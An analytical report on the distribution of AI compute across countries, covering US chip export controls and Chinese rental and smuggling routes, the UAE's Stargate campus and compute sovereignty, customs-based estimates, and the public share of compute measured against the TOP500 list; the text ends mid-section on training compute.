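A Chinese company that couldn't import a B200 could legally rent one in another country until November 2026. Buying one for its own data center abroad was harder. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Chinese developers therefore rented computing power in data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, which ownership figures list under other companies' names.

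The US government didn't know how much they were renting either. A US agency started mapping these arrangements in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). In November, researchers reported signs in Chinese models that the developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips (Outlook India, 2026, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*). Such signs can't show whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented legally.

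*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the US research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the US with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its model, ending unlicensed renting, smuggling and H200 sales would widen the US lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. This suggests that those three sources would supply about half of the compute available to Chinese firms, assuming the US total stayed the same.

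BIS (2026) intends the November rule to close the rental route by putting remote access under the same restrictions as physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 300 B300s. That is enough for experiments but far too little to train a leading model. Data centers that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

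The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. It formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced in January 2025 that the Trump administration never enforced.

The effects appeared quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes a sudden squeeze on Chinese developers. Nanos and colleagues say a gap remains because Chinese companies can still build data centers in the US itself and use them from abroad.

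### Adding up the parts

Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. Epoch's smuggling report implies a total closer to 1.1 million, because it says the 282,000 H100e allegedly diverted to China equal about a quarter of what the country had bought legally or made itself. The table uses 1.1 million.

| Part | H100e, end of 2025 | Plausible range |
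|---|---|---|
| H20s | 0.22 million | 0.20–0.24 million |
| Huawei's Ascends | 0.5 million | 0.46–0.61 million |
| Older legal Nvidia chips and other Chinese makers | 0.4 million | 0.15–0.54 million |
| **Bought legally or made in China** | **1.1 million** | **1.0–1.2 million** |
| Smuggled | 0.66 million | 0.29–1.6 million |
| **Total in China** | **1.8 million** | **1.3–2.8 million** |

The third row is the subtotal minus the two rows above it. The subtotal's range reflects only the difference between Epoch AI's two figures, so it is probably too narrow.

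China's share of the world's AI compute seems to be falling. In 2026, Huawei's 880,000 H100e, the licensed H200s and the suspicious trade would together add about 1.5 million H100e, less than 7% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship. Other Chinese makers and undetected smuggling would raise that percentage, but it also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips, which would lower it.

### Why the published shares differ

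Published estimates of China's share range from just over 5% to 18%, and most of the differences come from what they count:

- **Just over 5%** is the share of the world's H100e that Chinese companies own, without smuggled chips. Adding the central smuggling estimate gives about 9%. (Nvidia's sales already include the smuggled chips, so the world total doesn't change.)
- **About 10%** comes from customs data, which measure what enters a country and not who owns it.
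- **18%** is a share of chips by number. It overstates China's computing power because Chinese chips are weaker. In 2026, Huawei will make about 20% of the chips that it and Nvidia produce, but less than 4% of the compute.

Estimates of the ratio between US and Chinese compute vary for similar reasons. The seven American companies with known fleets owned 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost 16 times as much as Chinese companies had, not counting smuggled chips. The ratio falls to about 9 to 1 when smuggled chips are included, and would be about 10 to 1 if all the unidentified compute outside China were also American. Any published ratio from 7 to 1 to 10 to 1 would fit within the uncertainty about smuggling alone. Rhodium Group's ratio for 2027 is lower, at 6 or 7 to 1, partly because it counts the compute Chinese firms rent as theirs.

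Individual companies' spending shows a similar gap. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while four American hyperscalers planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of $163 billion each. Alibaba's money may also buy less compute. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, or around $40,000 per H100e, which is more than twice the B300's cost per H100e.

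Even a full H200 allowance would leave a Chinese developer with far less compute than its American rivals. It would provide 100,000 H100e, about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

The Chinese government publishes totals for computing power, but they combine AI chips with ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers. The totals are in exaFLOP/s (billions of billions of operations per second) at 16-bit or 32-bit precision, so converting one into H100e requires knowing which machines and which precision it covers. They also cover only capacity located in China, which leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad.

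### Have the controls worked?

Supporters argue that the controls protect America's lead in compute while China struggles to replace foreign chips. Anthropic makes this case strongly, though it competes with the Chinese developers the controls hold back. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) also argued that the US had gained a commanding lead, but that it was unlikely to keep it.

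Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake.

The production figures mostly support the first argument, at least for now. The controls on HBM restrict the part that China finds hardest to replace, and without foreign memory Huawei would make only a small fraction of the chips it makes now. Chinese developers also still prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI found that they had trained over 90% of 130 language models released from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. But smuggled chips may have added 60% to the compute China had bought legally or made itself, so enforcement has fallen well short of the rules.

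Huang's argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls. Huawei's output is expected to grow from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. But Beijing restricted H20 imports in 2025 after Washington had allowed them again, and it was slow to admit H200s, so China seems determined to build its own industry whether or not it can buy American chips. The Institute for Progress therefore argues that H200 exports would add to China's compute without doing much to slow that effort.

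In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, much depends on Chinese chip production. In the permissive scenario, Chinese firms can rent American compute through US hyperscalers. In the strict one, the US enforces its controls on renting and smuggling and stops selling H200s.

| US lead in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
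| Strict policy | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Huang is right that strict controls are what make Chinese production grow fast, the US lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict controls would still give the US a bigger lead in 2027, but the US would have given up the revenue from selling chips to China, and by 2030 China would depend much less on American chips.

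## The United Arab Emirates and the map of compute by country

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to host one of the largest AI data center projects outside the United States. The chips come from an American company, American companies may own them, and foreign customers may use many of them. So whether the project would make the UAE a major holder of compute depends on what "a country's compute" means.

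### What exists in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the US and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 leads a consortium with American partners. The partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. G42 is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the Emirati president's brother.

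The first gigawatt, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is under construction. Its first 200 megawatts were due to start running in 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described this as expected, and the campus had no confirmed running compute.

The table converts the planned megawatts into H100e, assuming Nvidia B300s in 72-chip racks. The announcements don't make clear whether the megawatts include cooling, so the table gives a figure for each case.

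| Stage | Power | H100e, if this is IT power | H100e, if this is facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 200 MW | 230,000 | 160,000 |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 1.1 million | 0.8 million |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 5.7 million | 4.1 million |

The first block would hold compute equal to at most 0.7% of the 33 million H100e that chip designers had sold by mid-2026. The whole campus would hold up to 17%, but the world total will be much larger by the time it is finished. Electricity is also a constraint. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now.

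The war that began in February 2026 has changed the plans. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near an air base that hosts US troops.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They said the first gigawatt would go ahead at the original site with extra protection, but the other four would probably be spread around the country, with some facilities underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned but that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the project's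 cost or schedule.

### One campus, four counts

The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so the campus depends on its approval. In return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States.

It is less clear who will own the chips. At the Stargate site in Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. If the partners copy that arrangement in Abu Dhabi, the chips in this Emirati project will be American-owned, but if G42 buys them, they will be Emirati-owned.

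The users could be in the UAE or abroad. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the completed gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, also wants the UAE to export AI services, so foreign customers would use some of the capacity.

For the first block, the UAE's compute could be anything from zero to 230,000 H100e:

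| Count by | The UAE's compute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 230,000 H100e | The chips are in Abu Dhabi |
| Owner | 230,000 or 0 | G42 or an American partner owns them |
| User | 69,000, for example | Emirati customers use 30% (an invented figure) |
| Chip supplier | 0 | Nvidia is American |

Such gaps are common in the AI supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where they operate. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position linked to its companies and four to its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither headquarters nor operations in a country prove that its government is in control.

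Amazon's damaged data centers show that location and ownership can both expose a data center to attack. Being in the Gulf put them within range of Iran's missiles, and they were probably targets because Amazon is American.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments often say that they want "compute sovereignty", but they rarely mean the same thing by it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the idea into three questions:

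1. How much AI compute is on the country's territory?
2. What is the nationality of the companies that own the data centers?
3. What is the nationality of the companies that supply the chips?

A country can do well on the first test and badly on the others. Stargate UAE will pass the first once it is running. Whether it passes the second depends on who owns it, and it will fail the third as long as it uses Nvidia's chips.

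To apply their scheme, Hawkins and his co-authors surveyed nine public cloud providers that together had about 70% of the global market. They counted cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training models. Most countries had no AI chips in any of these clouds.

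The survey is good evidence of which countries have any AI chips but a poor guide to how much compute they have, because it counts a region with a few hundred old chips the same as one with 100,000 new ones. It also leaves out private clusters such as Colossus 2.

### Following chips through customs

Customs records can help fill this gap because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. A chip sold to a data center in Texas, Frankfurt or Abu Dhabi has usually left Taiwan first, and each border crossing creates a record. The basic calculation is:

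**Compute that stays in a country = imports + domestic production − re-exports**

Domestic production matters mainly for China. Analysts also have to convert dollars into H100e, which requires a guess about the type of chip.

Most of the difficulty arises because AI chips rarely cross a border on their own. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025) compares them to the wheels of an imported car, which customs officials don't record separately. The US has a customs code for graphics processors, but imports under it are far too low to match Nvidia's production. This is probably because most of the chips arrive inside circuit boards and servers, according to *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026).

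De Soyres and colleagues therefore add up three broader codes, which cover servers, other computer units and parts. The three have to be combined because countries classify the same goods differently. In July 2025, the US recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the main server code, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the US under it. But the totals for all three codes were $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion, which differ by only 3%.

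The broad codes also cover ordinary servers and gaming cards. The table adds up monthly figures from the data behind that article, the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*. To allow roughly for ordinary equipment, the last column subtracts the average monthly imports of 2022, before the AI boom.

| Importer | Imports, first half of 2025 | Share of world imports | Share of the increase since 2022 |
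|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $106 billion | 39% | 49% |
| China and Hong Kong | $71 billion | 26% | 28% |
| European Union | $22 billion | 8% | 5% |
| Mexico | $17 billion | 6% | 7% |
| Everyone else | $57 billion | 21% | 11% |
| World | $272 billion | 100% | 100% |

Mexico ranks so high because its factories assemble servers for American customers. Hardware that goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas appears twice in the world total, once as a Mexican import and once as an American one. Leaving out Mexico's imports raises the US share of the increase to 52%.

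Goods that pass through Hong Kong or Singapore cause the same problem. Re-exports can also be missing from one country's records. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

Dollar values can mislead even when the route is clear. Google pays less than a third as much per H100e for its newest TPUs as Nvidia's customers pay for B300s. If customs values reflect those prices, a billion dollars of these TPUs contains more than three times as much compute as a billion dollars of B300s. Converting all imports to compute at Nvidia's prices would underestimate the compute in countries where Google installs its chips.

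### The American share

In October 2026, Epoch AI published its own estimates, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself (*Geopolitics of AI*). The US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026).

These figures are far above the table's 39% or 49%, partly because Epoch AI measures computing power, while the table measures the value of a broad class of computer equipment over a different period. But a gap this large means the 72% depends heavily on how Epoch AI separates AI servers from other equipment and traces where they go.

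Other evidence supports this. US imports from Taiwan reached $24.7 billion in December 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier, and overtook imports from China. Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026) links the rise to chips and servers for AI companies. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the more than 60 large sites in Epoch AI's July 2026 database were in China, although analysts probably find American sites more easily.

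The two customs percentages also imply that the US had nearly 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 68%. The US would have had about 24 million of the world's 33 million H100e in mid-2026, and about 10 million of those would have arrived in the previous six months.

This makes it possible to ask the three sovereignty questions about the US itself:

| Count by | US share, end of 2025 | Basis |
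|---|---|---|
| Location | About 68% | Customs records |
| Owner | At least 78% | Fleets of seven American companies |
| Chip supplier | At least 95% | All chips except Chinese designs |

The seven companies owned 15.6 million H100e, about 2 million more than there were in the US. So American companies must have had at least 2 million H100e in other countries, and more if foreign companies owned some of the chips in the US. Two million H100e is about as much AI compute as there was in China at the time. But the 2 million is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers, so it could easily be off by a million.

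### Everyone else: chips in place and plans

If the US received 72% of the compute and China about 10%, everyone else received about 18%, or roughly 6 million H100e by mid-2026. That 6 million includes the European Union, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, as well as Southeast Asia, Canada and the rest of the world. The first six can't have averaged more than 1 million each, which is less than Colossus 2 alone had in June.

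A list of known AI supercomputers gives a more detailed but older picture. Federal Reserve economists used this list, compiled by Epoch AI, which covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The table converts the original figures from 16-bit operations per second to H100s. "Rest of the world" includes Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf.

| Region | In place, July 2025 | Share | In place plus announced plans, 2030 |
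|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 million | 69% | 41 million |
| China | 360,000 or more | 18% | Not estimated |
| European Union | 85,000 | 4% | 2.6 million |
| Rest of the world | 200,000 | 10% | 33 million |

In July 2025, the known systems in Britain, India, Japan, South Korea, the Gulf and every other country in the last row together had less compute than Colossus 1 has now. The EU's known systems had less than half as much. If the list had covered every region equally well, the EU would have had about 500,000 H100e in total. The true figure could be higher, because American cloud companies' ordinary data centers in Europe are less likely to appear in a list of supercomputers.

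If the plans were carried out, the US share of known systems, excluding those in China, would fall from 83% to 54%, and the rest of the world's share would rise from 12% to 43%. De Soyres and colleagues highlight expansion plans in Asia and the Middle East.

There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen. Two-thirds of the total for the rest of the world appears only in 2030, the year to which the economists also assigned smaller projects that had no date. Nearly 90% of the EU's total falls in a single year, 2028, so it may depend on one or two very large projects. De Soyres and colleagues warn readers not to treat these numbers as a forecast.

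The Gulf has the widest gap between plans and working chips. Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of data centers. Together with the Emirati campus, that brings the two countries' plans to 11 gigawatts, which could support up to 12.5 million H100e if filled with B300s. That is about as much compute as the whole world had bought by mid-2025. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, Humain's 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion. But in September 2026 it was only trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية.

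Cheap energy may help the Gulf less than its governments hope. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modeled trade in computing services among 85 countries. Most of the cost of producing compute is chips and other hardware, which cost about the same everywhere, so the total differs between countries by only 12–20%. Slightly more expensive loans, or customers' doubts about a country's laws, can cancel out the benefit of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that credible institutions matter more, including stable regulation and good political relations with buyers. By that argument, missile attacks could damage the UAE's export plans more than a rise in power prices would.

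European governments are in a weaker position on energy and have fewer chips on order. According to Chatham House, the EU's AI Continent Action Plan commits to large-scale computing infrastructure for companies and start-ups. Several governments also fund supercomputers. Britain relies heavily on American clouds, even for sensitive work. Its intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*.

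### What a host government gains

A data center is subject to the laws of the country it is in, whoever owns it. The host government can inspect the site, tax it, require it to keep certain data in the country and, in an extreme case, cut off its electricity. It can also negotiate for a share of the capacity before it grants land and power. A country with no data centers has none of these options, and its companies have to send their data abroad.

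American companies also sell products that give customers more control than a standard cloud contract does. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. It finds that they can give customers more say over computing infrastructure, data and locally run models, but often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence.

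Critics think the word "sovereignty" is mostly marketing here. Tech Policy Press's *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls these products "Sovereignty as a Service" and notes that Nvidia, whose chief executive says every country needs sovereign AI, is supplying hardware to countries from Denmark to New Zealand. Nvidia has an interest in persuading every government to buy chips of its own.

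The critics' best argument is that foreign companies or governments can withdraw access. A paper summarized in CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that foreign companies' services can come with conditions, and that geopolitical changes can lead to restrictions or a complete loss of access. For example, the US rules of November 2026 require licenses for most sales of advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

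Because those rules make an exception for US companies, a country that wants as many chips as possible on its territory may do best by inviting an American owner. A country that wants its own companies to own the chips may have to wait for licenses. Inviting an American owner strengthens a country's position on the first of the three sovereignty questions, where the chips are, but weakens it on the second, who owns them.

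Foreign-owned data centers are also exposed to foreign law. The US and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Governments might also use these companies to regulate AI developers abroad, since a cloud provider can refuse to serve a customer that breaks the rules. To study this kind of influence, Richardson, Yi and colleagues compiled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the US for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*.

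The dependence is partly mutual. Chips already installed keep working when Washington changes its export rules, although the owner may struggle to replace them or add more. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi also has a strong interest in good relations with the Emirati government. The US government has a security problem too, because foreign sites may be harder to defend. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly see data centers as a way to harm their rivals.

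Few analysts think most countries could control the whole supply chain. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which governments work out where they depend on others, use several suppliers and insist on technical standards that make switching easier. The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* adds that a government needs some compute under its own control, ideally pooled with other countries, because it can't credibly threaten to leave a supplier if it has nowhere else to run its models. Even a modest reserve could keep essential services running during a dispute. But if the reserve consisted of Nvidia chips, its owners would still need American approval to expand it.

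## The TOP500 list and the public share of AI compute

Before companies built large AI clusters, governments and universities owned most of the world's fastest computers. People usually compared countries using the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest supercomputers. According to TOP500, the list began in June 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Germany. A new edition now comes out twice a year. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 162 American systems, 44 Japanese, 41 German and 30 Chinese.

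LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, currently leads the TOP500 list. It has less than 1% of the AI compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2, which isn't on the list.

### A test made for simulations

Entry is voluntary. To enter, operators run LINPACK, a program that solves a huge set of linear equations, and submit their speed:

**LINPACK score ≈ ⅔ × (number of equations)³ ÷ seconds taken**

LineShine's score is 2.198 exaFLOP/s. At that speed, it would solve 20 million equations in about 40 minutes.

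LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic. This suits simulations of weather or nuclear weapons, where small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI chips get most of their speed from low-precision arithmetic, so two machines with similar LINPACK scores can differ greatly in AI compute. Microsoft's Eagle scores 0.56 exaFLOP/s and Japan's Fugaku 0.44, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts Eagle's peak 8-bit speed at almost seven times Fugaku's.

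Most large AI clusters never appear on the list. Running the test takes a cluster away from paying work, and a score would show competitors how big the cluster is. Eagle is the only machine in the top ten of TOP500 (2026) that belongs to a cloud company. The top ten didn't change between June and November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 systems on the November list were new, a record low. The largest AI data centers kept growing quickly over the same period.

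China also stopped submitting its best machines. Sources give dates from 2021 to 2023 for this change but agree that US sanctions were a likely reason. Two of the missing machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.

LineShine's arrival in June 2026 hasn't filled the gap. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper on using AI to simulate atoms, describes experiments on LineShine and on a second Chinese machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS), which it calls exascale. CNIS isn't in the top ten. Exascale normally means at least 1 exaFLOP/s at 64 bits. Each of CNIS's AI chips can do 32.7 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so reaching that speed would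 take about 31,000 chips. At 16 bits, that many chips would equal at least 14,500 H100s, more than LineShine's H100 equivalent.

### LineShine and Colossus 2 in the same unit

LineShine has no AI chips, so converting its capacity into H100e is partly guesswork. TOP500 lists 13,789,440 cores, and each processor has 304, which makes 45,360 processors. Each processor can do 60.3 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 120.6 trillion at 32 bits. If the speed doubles again at 16 bits, the machine peaks at 10.9 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 11,000 H100s at the same precision.

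A second benchmark, HPL-MxP, supports the assumption. It lets machines do most of their calculations at low precision. LineShine scored 7.92 exaFLOP/s on it, well above its 32-bit peak of 5.5 exaFLOP/s, so it must be faster at 16 bits than at 32. But it came only fourth, while El Capitan, the American machine it had beaten on LINPACK, scored 16.7 exaFLOP/s.

| Machine | LINPACK score (64-bit) | Peak speed (16-bit) | H100e |
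|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.20 exaFLOP/s | 10.9 exaFLOP/s | 11,000 |
| El Capitan | 1.81 exaFLOP/s | 44 exaFLOP/s | 44,000 |
| Eagle | 0.56 exaFLOP/s | 14 exaFLOP/s | 14,400 |
| Colossus 2, December 2026 | Not submitted | 1,460 exaFLOP/s | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 2 has about 130 times as much AI compute as LineShine, the system at the top of the TOP500 list. Eagle, in seventh place, also has more AI compute than LineShine.

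LineShine probably wouldn't be first even at 64 bits if the companies took part. At Eagle's LINPACK speed per chip, about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine, and Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100s and H200s in early 2025. A bigger cluster would lose some efficiency, but hardly enough to cancel out having 3.5 times as many chips. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine wouldn't make the top five if the hyperscalers submitted their systems (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

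### A list of AI supercomputers

Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim tried to build a better list for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025). Their dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to have AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

The researchers ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster", covering the whole period in 12-day windows. The searches returned over 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

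They also used the TOP500, which gives the number of cores but often not the number of chips, so the chips have to be calculated from the cores. For example, JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer, is listed with 4,801,344 cores. Each of its Nvidia GH200 chips combines a 72-core processor with an H100-class GPU that counts as 132 cores, for a total of 204. Dividing 4,801,344 by 204 gives exactly 23,536 chips.

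Pilz and colleagues estimated that they had found 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage was very uneven:

| Chips | Share in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100s and H200s | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300s | 18% |
| Nvidia A100s | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H800s and A800s, made for China | Under 1.5% |

The dataset that Epoch AI maintains includes 43% of Meta's H100s but none of Apple's. But Epoch AI's newer estimates for the largest sites rely on satellite images and permits.

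Companies' share of the performance in the dataset rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Mixed ownership accounts for the rest. The leading company systems grew 2.7× a year and the leading public ones 1.9×, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years.

The 15% figure almost certainly overstates the public share of all AI compute. Governments publicize their supercomputers more often than companies do, so the systems missing from the dataset are mostly private. If the dataset contained every public machine but only 10–20% of total capacity, the public share of the total would be 15% of that 10–20%, or 1.5–3%. The true figure for early 2025 was probably closer to this range than to 15%.

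### What governments and universities have now

The largest known public machines can be added up directly. The table uses 16-bit speeds, which favors some older machines, because a chip that is no faster at 8 bits than at 16 counts for half as much in the usual H100e as it does here.

| Machine | Location | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | US | 44,000 | 22% of Colossus 1 in March 2025 |
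| Aurora | US | At most 44,000 | Pilz and colleagues rank El Capitan as the largest public system |
| JUPITER | Germany | 23,500 | Core count |
| Frontier | US | 14,600 | Chip count |
| CNIS | China | At least 14,500 | 64-bit speed |
| LineShine | China | 11,000 | Core count and assumed 16-bit speed |
| Alps | Switzerland | 10,400 | Core count |
| Isambard-AI | Britain | 5,400 | 5,448 GH200 chips |
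| Fugaku | Japan | 2,200 | 8-bit speed |
| **Total** | | **About 170,000** | |

It isn't certain that both Chinese machines belong here. LineShine is at a national supercomputing center, but its developers reportedly did without public funding.

These nine machines together have about 0.7% of the roughly 26 million H100e running in mid-2026, assuming a one-quarter deployment lag. Colossus 2 has almost nine times as much compute as all nine combined. Including smaller public machines would raise the share, perhaps to 1% or a little more.

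The dataset gives a similar answer. The world's running compute grew from about 7 million to 26 million H100e in the 15 months after March 2025. If the public share was 1.5–3% at the start of that period and public compute grew 1.9× a year, the share would have fallen to 0.9–1.8%. However, 1.9× is the growth rate of the leading public systems, and total public compute may have grown at a different rate.

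University clusters barely change the total. Princeton bought 300 H100s in 2024, and the University of Texas at Austin announced a cluster of 600 the same year. A hundred clusters the size of the Texas one would add 60,000 H100e, or about 0.2% of the world's running compute.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing. Its pilot started in January 2024, and Heim estimated its initial capacity at about 5,000 H100s. Much of this capacity was time on existing government machines or donations from companies, so adding it to the table would count some chips twice.

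### The next American machines

The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier, and is building more machines for its Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science. The first, an AMD system called Lux at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has started running (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Two more for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

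The biggest plans are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two systems there, Equinox with 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. At 2.53 H100e per chip, Equinox would have 25,300 H100e and Solstice 253,000. Solstice would have more AI compute than all nine machines in the table combined, but only about a sixth as much as Colossus 2 has now.

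Equinox was due in 2026, but Solstice may take much longer. In July 2026, Argonne was still asking companies for ideas about a 100,000-GPU center to be funded largely by private investors (Smith, 2026, in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). This center appears to be Solstice. If so, Solstice may not count as public, because in the dataset a private project counts as "public/private" only if a government provides more than a quarter of the money.

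### What academics can get

Public ownership doesn't guarantee that academics can use a machine. El Capitan, the largest in the table, helps the US government maintain its nuclear weapons. Many research groups share time on other public systems. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the program's first year. If they shared Equinox equally, each would get the equivalent of 85 H100s.

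Surveys suggest that most academics have much less computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at 3 or less out of 5, and only about 10% had access to H100s, two years after Nvidia released them. The sample is small, and researchers short of chips may have been more likely to answer.

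By contrast, in an earlier and larger survey of more than 400 AI researchers, more respondents saw the main constraint as a lack of talented people than as a lack of compute. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published the results in 2023. But its survey included researchers in industry and took place before the boom that followed ChatGPT. Neither survey shows how much compute academics have in late 2026.

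Academics can also rent chips. At $2 an hour each, 1,000 H100s cost about $1.5 million a month, more than many research grants. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* concludes that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, who end up working with smaller models.

### What this much compute allows

A lot of AI research needs only a few chips. Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s could reproduce Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Running and modifying open models takes less compute than training them, so a university can study how a model represents facts, test it for dangerous behavior or adapt it to a new language.

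For larger models, a common rule of thumb gives the compute required for training:

**Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text**

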